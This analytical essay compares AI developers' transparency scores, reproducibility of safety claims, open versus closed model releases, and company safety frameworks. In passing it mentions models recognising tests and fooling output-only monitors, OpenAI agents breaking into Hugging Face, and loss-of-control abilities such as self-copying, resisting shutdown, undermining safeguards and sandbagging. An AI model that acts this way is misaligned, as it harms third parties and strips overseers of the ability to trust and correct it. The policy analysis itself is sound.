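For example, a company earns a point for stating how much computing power its final training run used. The score measures disclosure and doesn't directly measure safety, so a company that published terrible test results would score higher than one that kept good results private.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. They compiled reports for six more from public documents, with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could contest their scores, and this stage raised the average by almost ten points.

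The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100, compared with 58 for the 14 companies in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and how people use their models. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

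Nine companies appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index researchers |

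These nine companies fell by about six points on average, from 55 to 49, which is about a third of the headline fall. The rest came from a change in the companies scored. The five that dropped out had averaged a little over 60 in 2024, and the four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22.

Even the six points are hard to interpret, because the test changed. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for saying that its language model could generate text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers compiled some, including those for Anthropic and Mistral. This puts those two companies at a disadvantage, because a company can use its own report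 to disclose facts that appear nowhere else. The self-written reports scored roughly twice as high in 2025, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in openness, since companies that decline to write a report are probably more secretive anyway.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from facts that a company once disclosed and later withheld. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much text it trained on. OpenAI published less about how it enforces its rules against misuse. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. It had listed the kinds of behaviour it trained Llama 2 to avoid, but did not do so for Llama 4. It also stopped stating how many chips it used, although it gave the total hours of chip time, which is arguably more useful for estimating the computing power involved.

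According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when asked fell from 74% to 30%. One company that refused said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

There seems to have been no 2026 edition so far, although Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in a journal this year. The next edition should be informative because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers aligned their questions with the official template. If scores on training data rise together across companies with different ambitions, the law will be the most likely cause.

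### What Mistral's fall implies

Mistral, a French company that sells language models, had the steepest fall in openness, though it has not made superintelligence its goal. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has openly dismissed talk of AGI. Mistral therefore appears to be a strong counterexample to the claim that aiming at superintelligence makes companies secretive.

But the index compared two very different products. In 2024 it scored Mistral 7B, a small model with open weights, and in 2025 it scored Medium 3, a closed model available through Mistral's service. The researchers also compiled the 2025 report themselves. The 37-point drop therefore partly reflects a change in which model counted as the flagship. Still, Mistral earned none of the 34 points for information about how it built Medium 3, so a company can become very secretive about its main product for ordinary commercial reasons.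 The pursuit of superintelligence could still be an additional cause at other companies.

The timing of Meta's fall also weakens it as evidence. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report in April 2025, almost three months before Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs. He may already have had superintelligence in mind, but a disappointing model and strong competition are enough to explain the missing report.

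Across the 13 companies, whether a company has declared superintelligence as its aim is a poor predictor of its score. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have all declared it, and they scored between 26 and 35. Neither IBM, which scored highest, nor Midjourney, which scored lowest, has declared it. Alibaba, which scored 26, and DeepSeek, which scored 32, let anyone download models while saying very little about how they made them.

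The kind of customer a company serves explains more of the difference in openness. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know whether a model's training data could get them sued, and IBM advertises its openness for that reason. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39. Cost may matter too. IBM put the total cost of the model it reported on at about $10 million, so it had less to protect than a company that spends far more. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power are the most secretive. The pursuit of superintelligence could reduce openness indirectly, by leading companies to build very expensive models whose methods they want to guard.

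Companies disclose little about their training data partly because of lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and any developer in a similar case would be unwise to list its sources. Google gave the researchers several reasons for its own omissions. It feared that details of its training data would help people poison the data by planting harmful material for the model to learn from, and that figures for computing power would reveal trade secrets. It also said there was no standard way to report environmental effects, which may be true but has little to do with safety or superintelligence.

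### Safety claims that outsiders can't check

A company may use its safety claims to justify releasing a model, so those claims deserve more scrutiny than its sales figures. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that in practice safety claims get less. NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences. They write that researchers in most of the field expect more evidence for more consequential claims, but that with frontier models this expectation is often reversed.

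A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is a low-stakes result. Anyone with the code, the weights and the photographs can repeat the test and should get nearly the same accuracy. The stakes are much higher when a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous amount of help with making a biological weapon. To check this claim, a scientist would need to know what tasks the testers set, how much help counted as dangerous and why, and what the tests left out. Companies almost never publish the testing procedure or the reasoning behind the threshold.

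Vishwarupe and colleagues rank the kinds of claim by judgement and did not try to repeat a sample of published results. The index allows a rough check. Twelve of its 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time, which fits the argument. However, only two companies published enough code and prompts for others to repeat their ability tests, and only one did so for its risk tests. Companies' claims about their models' abilities are therefore almost as hard to reproduce from their own documents as their claims about safety.

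Outsiders can get around the problem more easily when measuring a model's abilities, because they can buy access and run a public test themselves. They can't do that for a model the company uses only internally, or for a version without its safeguards, which is often the version that matters for judging danger.

Testing has also become less reliable. Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments in which models' deceptive answers fooled every automated monitor that judged only output. If a company's monitor had this fault, the company's published safety score would be wrong, and another laboratory would need the original prompts and scoring rules to discover why.

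As a remedy, they propose that the conference require authors to list every safety claim in a paper and match its strength to the evidence they can show. Authors would publish their prompts, code and scoring rules if doing so would cause no material harm. If publication would help attackers, independent reviewers would examine the material in confidence. If even confidential review was impossible, authors could still describe their experience, but couldn't use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

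The last rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it lets companies keep dangerous material secret but stops them from basing strong conclusions on it. But a conference can enforce its rules only by rejecting papers. Companies make their most important safety claims in documents they publish themselves, and a company that disliked the rules could stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply, in effect, that companies and regulators rely on the authority of peer-reviewed research, so a stricter standard there would spread. That seems plausible for test methods, but less so for a company's judgement that its own model is safe.

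### When secrecy is justified

Preventing misuse is the most convincing reason to withhold information. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop, and so would a detailed test of how well a model helps with a weapon. Preventing theft is a good reason to keep particular defences secret, but it doesn't require complete silence. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, described in general terms how they protect their model weights, and the researchers thought this did little or no harm to their security.

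Secrecy to protect an advantage over rivals is harder to assess. A company that spends billions on a model has a fair claim to keep some of its methods secret, and if the 2013 race model is right, helping a close follower may make everyone less safe. Google argues that even a figure for total computing power, combined with other facts, could help rivals reconstruct its approach. But research groups such as Epoch AI already publish estimates of that figure for many models, so a well-informed competitor would probably learn little from the exact number.

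The main harm of secrecy is that mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 300 of them were in the model's training data. A model that has memorized those 300 answers and gets half of the rest right will score 65%, although it can answer only 50% of new questions. Detecting this requires comparing the test with the training data, which only the company can do. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap. Because the error makes its model look better, the company has less incentive to look for it than a rival or a sceptical academic.

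Besides losing the chance to check results, outside safety researchers who can only send questions to a model and read the replies can't study its internal workings or compare versions from before and after safety training. Only five companies in the index said how they give outside researchers free credits to use their models, and these credits only let researchers send more questions.

These arguments justify more secrecy about some things than others. If a company published how it chose its danger threshold, who did the testing and how long the testers had, outsiders could better judge its safety claims and would learn almost nothing about its training. The company could share the prompts for a weapons test with reviewers in confidence. Keeping a training method secret would do much less harm to public safety, although other scientists would learn less.

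A disclosure also loses much of its value if it comes late. Companies usually describe a model's tests and limitations in a model card or system card, which people need when they decide whether to use the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", and still hadn't published it a week later. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. Hurry could explain both delays without any decision to hide information.

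### Where companies now disclose more

Some companies disclosed more about danger in 2026 than before. In its April 2026 safety policy, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as it can manage, and to giving outside reviewers private versions. It published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organisations that month. Britain's AI Security Institute and CETaS, a British research centre, carried out their own evaluations. In one test, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents instead of a live web search, because changing search results would have made the test impossible to repeat.

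Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure by any company so far, but still inadequate. Important parts of the risk report were redacted, much of the testing relied on internal methods, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Their criticism is scientifically fair, but for the public, a redacted report and two outside evaluations are much better than the delayed model cards of a year earlier.

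OpenAI has also become more open about some things. It has published a warning about Astra's hacking ability, figures on how much research its agents do, and an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which it asked METR to investigate. It has kept its training methods secret. An incident report can embarrass a company and invite lawsuits, but it gives competitors little help in building a better model, so a company racing them can still publish one.

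## Who gets access to the models

Outsiders can check much more of what a company says about a model if they can use the model. The form of access determines how much they can check and how much control the company keeps.

### From internal use to open weights

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What outsiders can test | What the company can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff | Nothing, unless the company invites them in | It can stop using the model or retrain it |
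| Restricted release | Selected organisations | Those organisations can test it, often under confidentiality terms | It can withdraw access or add safeguards |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Anyone can study its answers, but not its weights | It can ban users, change the model or shut it down |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost everything, including how the model behaves without its safeguards | Almost nothing, although it can publish a better version |

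A company can't undo everything a model does, even if it uses the model only internally. OpenAI could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it couldn't reverse the break-in.

A company that restricts access to a model can keep control of it over time only if it doesn't share the weights. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who had applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them.

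Offering a model as a public service lets many more people look for faults in it, but the company can change the model at any time, so a researcher who finds a fault in March may not be able to reproduce it in April. People who have downloaded the weights can keep testing the same model for years, but the company can't correct mistakes in their copies.

### How Meta closed its models, then opened some

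Meta used to argue for open weights more forcefully than any other large American company. In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that open source would stop a few companies from concentrating power and help society use AI "more evenly and safely" (quoted in Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, 2025). He also had business reasons. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so it lost no revenue by giving Llama away, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. Llama's licence still required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which included Meta's largest rivals, to ask for permission.

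Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to open a model if its abilities changed significantly. His warning in July 2025 about being "careful" was therefore less of a reversal than it seemed, though he now tied that caution to something Meta was actively trying to build.

In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported that Zuckerberg was turning the company towards a paid model, Avocado. People familiar with the plans said it might be closed so that Meta could sell access to it. Shortly before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Meta would eventually open versions of its new models, but first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure that an open release added no new level of danger. Alexandr Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed.

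Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported. Anyone could use it free through Meta's website and app, but only selected partners could build products on it. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

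The first, Meta's Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August. Meta made it by distillation, training the small model on the outputs of its larger, closed Muse Spark. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, alter and sell it with few conditions (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026).

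Meta kept that promise on 15 October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. The model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion at a time, so it runs faster than its size suggests. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers working together. Its licence is stricter than Glimmer's, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but evidently not all, use the model for free. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, described the release as a conditional return to openness.

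Three days earlier, Meta had launched stronger models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces the Muse Wonder series as the company's most capable models, available through Meta's own services. Meta must have withheld their weights, because that week it called the weaker Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model.

### Safety, revenue or competition?

Wang later gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg, as quoted in Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, that early in training the model had "triggered some high risk areas", particularly in biology. Axios's report partly supports him, because its sources mentioned safety before the launch, when Meta didn't yet have to defend the decision.

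*Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture and training data of Muse Spark among the facts Meta didn't disclose. The risk that someone could use the model to make a biological weapon would be a good reason to keep its weights private, but it can't explain all of these omissions. The number of weights, for example, wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, though it might be useful to a competitor.

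In October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a later model in the same family, which the safety explanation also has to account for. Meta said the model had received additional safety training and met the thresholds for release in Meta's safety framework. Such training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train it to stop refusing. Removing dangerous material from the training data would probably be a more durable protection, because the model would contain less dangerous information. Meta may also have decided that Muse Spark Open added little to the danger from Chinese models that anyone could already download. In its announcement, Meta cited only the extra training and the thresholds, and promised a full evaluation report later.

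Revenue better explains the timing of the closure. Four months before Muse Spark appeared, Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to sell access, and the preview for selected partners was a first step towards selling to businesses. This was a change from 2024, when Zuckerberg could say open releases cost Meta nothing. By 2026, Meta was also spending far more on computing, so it had higher costs to recover.

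Competition is a less straightforward explanation for the closure. A company that has fallen behind can win developers by giving its models away, yet Meta kept Muse Spark closed while it was still behind. The model came fourth on an index of ten tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, scoring 52 points, while the leading models from OpenAI and Google tied at 57. But Meta had just rebuilt its methods from scratch and may have thought they would soon be worth protecting.

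The case for a competitive motive is stronger for the reopening. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg presented American open models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers whose models were getting close to the best American ones. She added that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. Patience saw the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto personal computers, which Meta doesn't make. An open release also strengthened Zuckerberg's request that Washington loosen the rules on training data. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Zuckerberg also defended distillation, the method behind Glimmer. Zuckerberg argued that people may learn from anything they can observe, and warned that the US couldn't lead if it restricted the practice.

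The models Meta keeps closed are the best clue to its motives. By April, months before Meta launched Muse Wonder, Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay proprietary. This could have been a sensible precaution, since larger models are often more dangerous, but a rule based on size also protects whichever model is most valuable. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after launching it, slightly longer than the two-month lead Zuckerberg values, and only once it had a better model to sell.

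In September Zuckerberg criticised labs for "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Muse Wonder is consistent with this criticism because the public can use it. But it is a closed model, so Meta can change its terms or withdraw it, which weakens his argument about the balance of power.

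Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. The directors could stop a dangerous release if they are willing to oppose a chief executive who controls most of the shareholder votes, but the arrangement doesn't require Meta to open any of its models.

### What other ambitious companies release

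In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. It then kept the weights of its main language models private until August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Competition probably influenced the decision to release open weights. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

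Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might. It still fell short of the "high" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. Retraining the model this way is a much better test for open weights than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. But it can't rule out that someone will find a better method after the release, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the weights.

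Alibaba gives away many Qwen models but keeps its strongest ones closed. In April 2026 Axios called this a reversal, but Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025. That was eight months before its chief executive declared superintelligence the goal, so the declaration can't have started the practice. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it can earn money both by selling access to its strongest models and by renting computers to people who use the free ones.

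DeepSeek and Moonshot are stronger counterexamples. The founders of both have described AGI as their aim, and both companies release the weights of leading models. Moonshot's Kimi chatbot first ran on closed models, so the company has become more open. Open weights can help a Chinese company reach foreign customers who don't want to send it their data, and can let other firms supply the chips to run its models. These advantages may shrink if either company takes the lead, so both may be releasing weights more because they are behind than out of principle.

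Open models are now close behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so open models are probably further behind the best models that exist.

### The safety case for and against open weights

Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 specialists in November 2024 for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of the convening, argues that openness can make AI safer by letting more people examine models and build protections suited to their own languages and communities.

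Open models have some practical advantages for safety work. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, but many closed services hide these numbers. Without them, a developer can't calculate some standard measures of how well a model detects harmful content. Researchers can also study the inside of an open model, and Google DeepMind has published tools for doing this with its Gemma 2 models. A developer who holds the weights also needn't worry that an unexpected update will break a safety filter.

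François and colleagues also draw on the history of computer security, where American officials have described a general consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. Zuckerberg makes the same argument and cites companies such as Hugging Face that used open models to repair vulnerabilities after recent attacks. The comparison is less convincing for biology, because nobody can get a vaccine to millions of people overnight the way a software company can send a repair to millions of computers.

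The proceedings acknowledge serious gaps in safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images and sound, and in agents' defences against hidden malicious instructions. Closed services usually come with some filters, while people who build on open models often have to assemble their own. The participants included staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. The group also reported its conclusions before open models became as good at hacking as they are now.

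The main argument against open weights is that a company can't undo a release. If it later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't monitor how people use their copies or ban those who misuse them. Other developers may also add tools that make the model more capable than it was in the company's tests. Bostrom's worry about openness applies too, because strong open models bring more developers close to the front of the race.

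Whether a company should release a model depends largely on how much danger the release would add. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding another protects few people and deprives researchers of a useful tool. The case for caution is strongest for the first open model with a dangerous ability.

### Restricted release and the US government

Restricted release is an attempt to use the months before others have equally capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

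If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can download a similar model. They can fix many vulnerabilities in that time, but Anthropic has to choose who gets early access, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large software company. A restricted release also gives the chosen firms a commercial advantage. Even so, the choice of partners and the stated danger fit a security motive better than a plan to reserve the model for AI research.

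In April Anthropic chose to restrict access to Mythos Preview. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Because the government forced this withdrawal, it isn't evidence of how open Anthropic wanted to be.

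OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its agreement was formally voluntary, but a government that can use export controls is hard to refuse. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, nevertheless described the result as a licensing system in practice.

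Zuckerberg objects to delays like these. He wrote in August that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's lead, so he would rather give officials unfinished models during training. The June withdrawal supports both sides of the argument about openness. The government could remove a closed model that worried it, but couldn't have recalled weights people had already downloaded. However, everyone who relied on the model also lost access, because one company controlled it.

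### The gap between internal and public use

Companies seldom publish when their staff began using a model, so outsiders can only roughly estimate how long staff had it before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff, who used it for work such as programming and customer support, could have had it for up to seven months before release. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 and released a somewhat different version nearly four months later. About two months passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5, not counting any earlier use inside Anthropic.

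These dates don't suggest that the gap has widened as companies have pursued superintelligence, but they are too few, and measure too many different things, to rule it out. Companies can have good reasons to wait before releasing a model, including safety tests and a shortage of chips for serving customers. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause on general releases because its misuse filters need work. The pause will probably lengthen its gap for a reason unrelated to hoarding.

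The delay between using a model internally and selling access to it matters more when the model can do AI research. If a company used a model internally for three months and progressed at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a rival still working at the old rate would fall 2.7 months further behind before it could buy access. That lead could grow with each generation if every new model helps build the next.

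When a company uses a model only internally, it also avoids the scrutiny that comes with having customers. Outside researchers can't look for faults, and the public can't tell how capable the model is or what the company uses it for. The company could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing the date its staff first used each model and the kinds of work they gave it. Rivals would learn little about how to build the model, and outsiders could see whether the gap between internal use and public release was growing.

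## What company safety frameworks promise

A company that keeps a model for its own use avoids most outside scrutiny, but it may still have promised to limit what it does with that model. Companies make most such promises in their safety frameworks. Their own staff usually decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need more protection and whether those protections are adequate.

### How a framework works

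OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the whole procedure. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but the April 2025 version still seems to be the latest.

OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria. AI must have a plausible way to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be immediate or irreversible, and something people couldn't have caused with the tools of about 2021. The three kinds of ability that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The measurement requirement can exclude a grave danger because nobody yet knows how to test for it, though the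 requirement is sensible in a procedure that relies on test scores.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives "meaningful" help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Reviewers could disagree about what counts as "meaningful". If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one reviewer could say it had tripled the danger and another that the novice would still almost certainly fail.

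Staff then test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker might get round the refusals. They compare its scores with cut-offs they chose in advance and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials. Outsiders can apply the same definitions and reach a different conclusion. In July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models already appeared to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI first applied that label in September, to Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*.

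If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI plans separate safeguards against people misusing it and against the model itself acting harmfully. For example, it might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and cut its internet access. The advisory group judges whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase OpenAI does not quantify. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and make the final decision. They can act without waiting for the group's advice, but the board can reverse their decisions.

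Finally, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks they are necessary. The promise covers "major deployments", so the public might never see the results for a model that stays inside the company.

### Six companies compared

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts less weight on checking each release against a fixed list of protections. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, explaining why it thinks their benefits justify the remaining danger. It also publishes goals for improving its protections, which it says are not hard commitments.

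The table compares these two texts with the frameworks that four other companies published in 2025.

| Company and version | What triggers action | Who decides | Can it stop training? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Yes, at Critical | Yes, including important agents that only staff use |
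| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known or new chemical and biological weapons, AI able to commit sabotage, automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Yes, but it commits to a delay only in certain competitive situations | Yes, if the model adds significantly to the risk from sabotage or automated research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Google's internal governance councils | No clear promise to halt | Yes, for large-scale use of models that reach the AI research levels |
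| Meta, February 2025 | Ability to bring about specified catastrophes through hacking or chemical and biological weapons | Senior leaders | Yes, at the critical level | Partly, by limiting which staff can use a dangerous model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High or critical ability in weapons, hacking or autonomous work | Executives or their delegates | Yes, if it can't reduce the risk enough | Partly, through early tests and security rules |
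| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on tests of dangerous requests and dishonesty | Staff it names as "risk owners" | No clear promise to halt | Little detail |

Meta has since given its independent directors a say over its release criteria. At the other five companies, executives or internal bodies still make the ordinary decisions. Anthropic limits them the most in one respect. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the danger from other companies' models, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

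The promises to stop training also differ in strength. OpenAI commits to halt development of a Critical model "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The company writes that standard itself, so it controls how hard the halt is to end. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed a stricter rule that would require developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this rule into effect.

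Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. This promise is unusually useful because outsiders would learn something about a powerful model even if Anthropic never sold it.

Safe Superintelligence appears to have published no safety framework. On its website, the company promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities but doesn't say what test result would make it stop. It has no products, so a framework built around product releases would do little to constrain it.

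### Automated AI research

For a company pursuing superintelligence, the most relevant threshold is the one for AI that can do AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At this level, OpenAI requires only stronger security, so it can continue to automate its research as fast as it likes if it protects the model well.

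The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if a research agent were better than any human scientist, or if new generations of models took a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. It gives the example of a jump like the one from o1 to o3 taking only four weeks. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, it may come close to this level, at which it has promised to halt, so it needs to work out safeguards for the level before then.

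A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the speed test would come too late. At five times the old pace, seven months of waiting would allow almost three years' worth of progress. The post also says that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation of models or said how long "several months" is, and that no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. These are good objections to the speed test, but OpenAI can also declare the threshold crossed as soon as it has a superhuman research agent. Whether it would do so in time depends on how readily its staff recognise such an agent.

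There are also two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is for the rate of AI progress to double, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend points to even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the new rate both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. For example, if a year's progress used to multiply a model's effective computing power by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by about 81, as much as two years did before.

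METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, which is very close to that doubling. But METR measured clearly defined tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities overall. The July wording also excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up Anthropic's research but other obstacles keep total progress steady. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That is reasonable if the worry is a sudden surge in capabilities, but people could still be losing control of the research while its overall speed stayed the same.

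Applying any of these definitions takes a lot of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Crossing the current threshold would not automatically stop Anthropic's research. An outside reviewer would have to examine the next Risk Report if its redactions kept readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic also plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

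### Loss of human control

Companies find it harder to set a threshold for losing control of a model, because the danger depends on the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Anthropic's threshold covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting and catastrophic effects. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety.

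In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI puts the abilities most closely tied to loss of control in a separate group for further research. They include a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown, undermine its safeguards, and deliberately do badly on tests. These research categories have no High or Critical levels of their own, but they can still affect which safeguards a model needs. For example, a model rated High in hacking may need stronger safeguards if it can also work unsupervised for long periods.

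xAI chose a number instead. In its 2025 framework, a model qualified for release if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. Outsiders can check a limit like that easily, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

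The argument for this clause is that once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere, OpenAI's strictest filters prevent little harm but still get in the way of scientists with legitimate questions. This resembles the case for open weights.

The objection is that the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempted misuse and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still be more protective. Its promise not to increase the overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk has increased. It would also struggle to confirm how good a rival's safeguards were, because companies keep many of the details secret.

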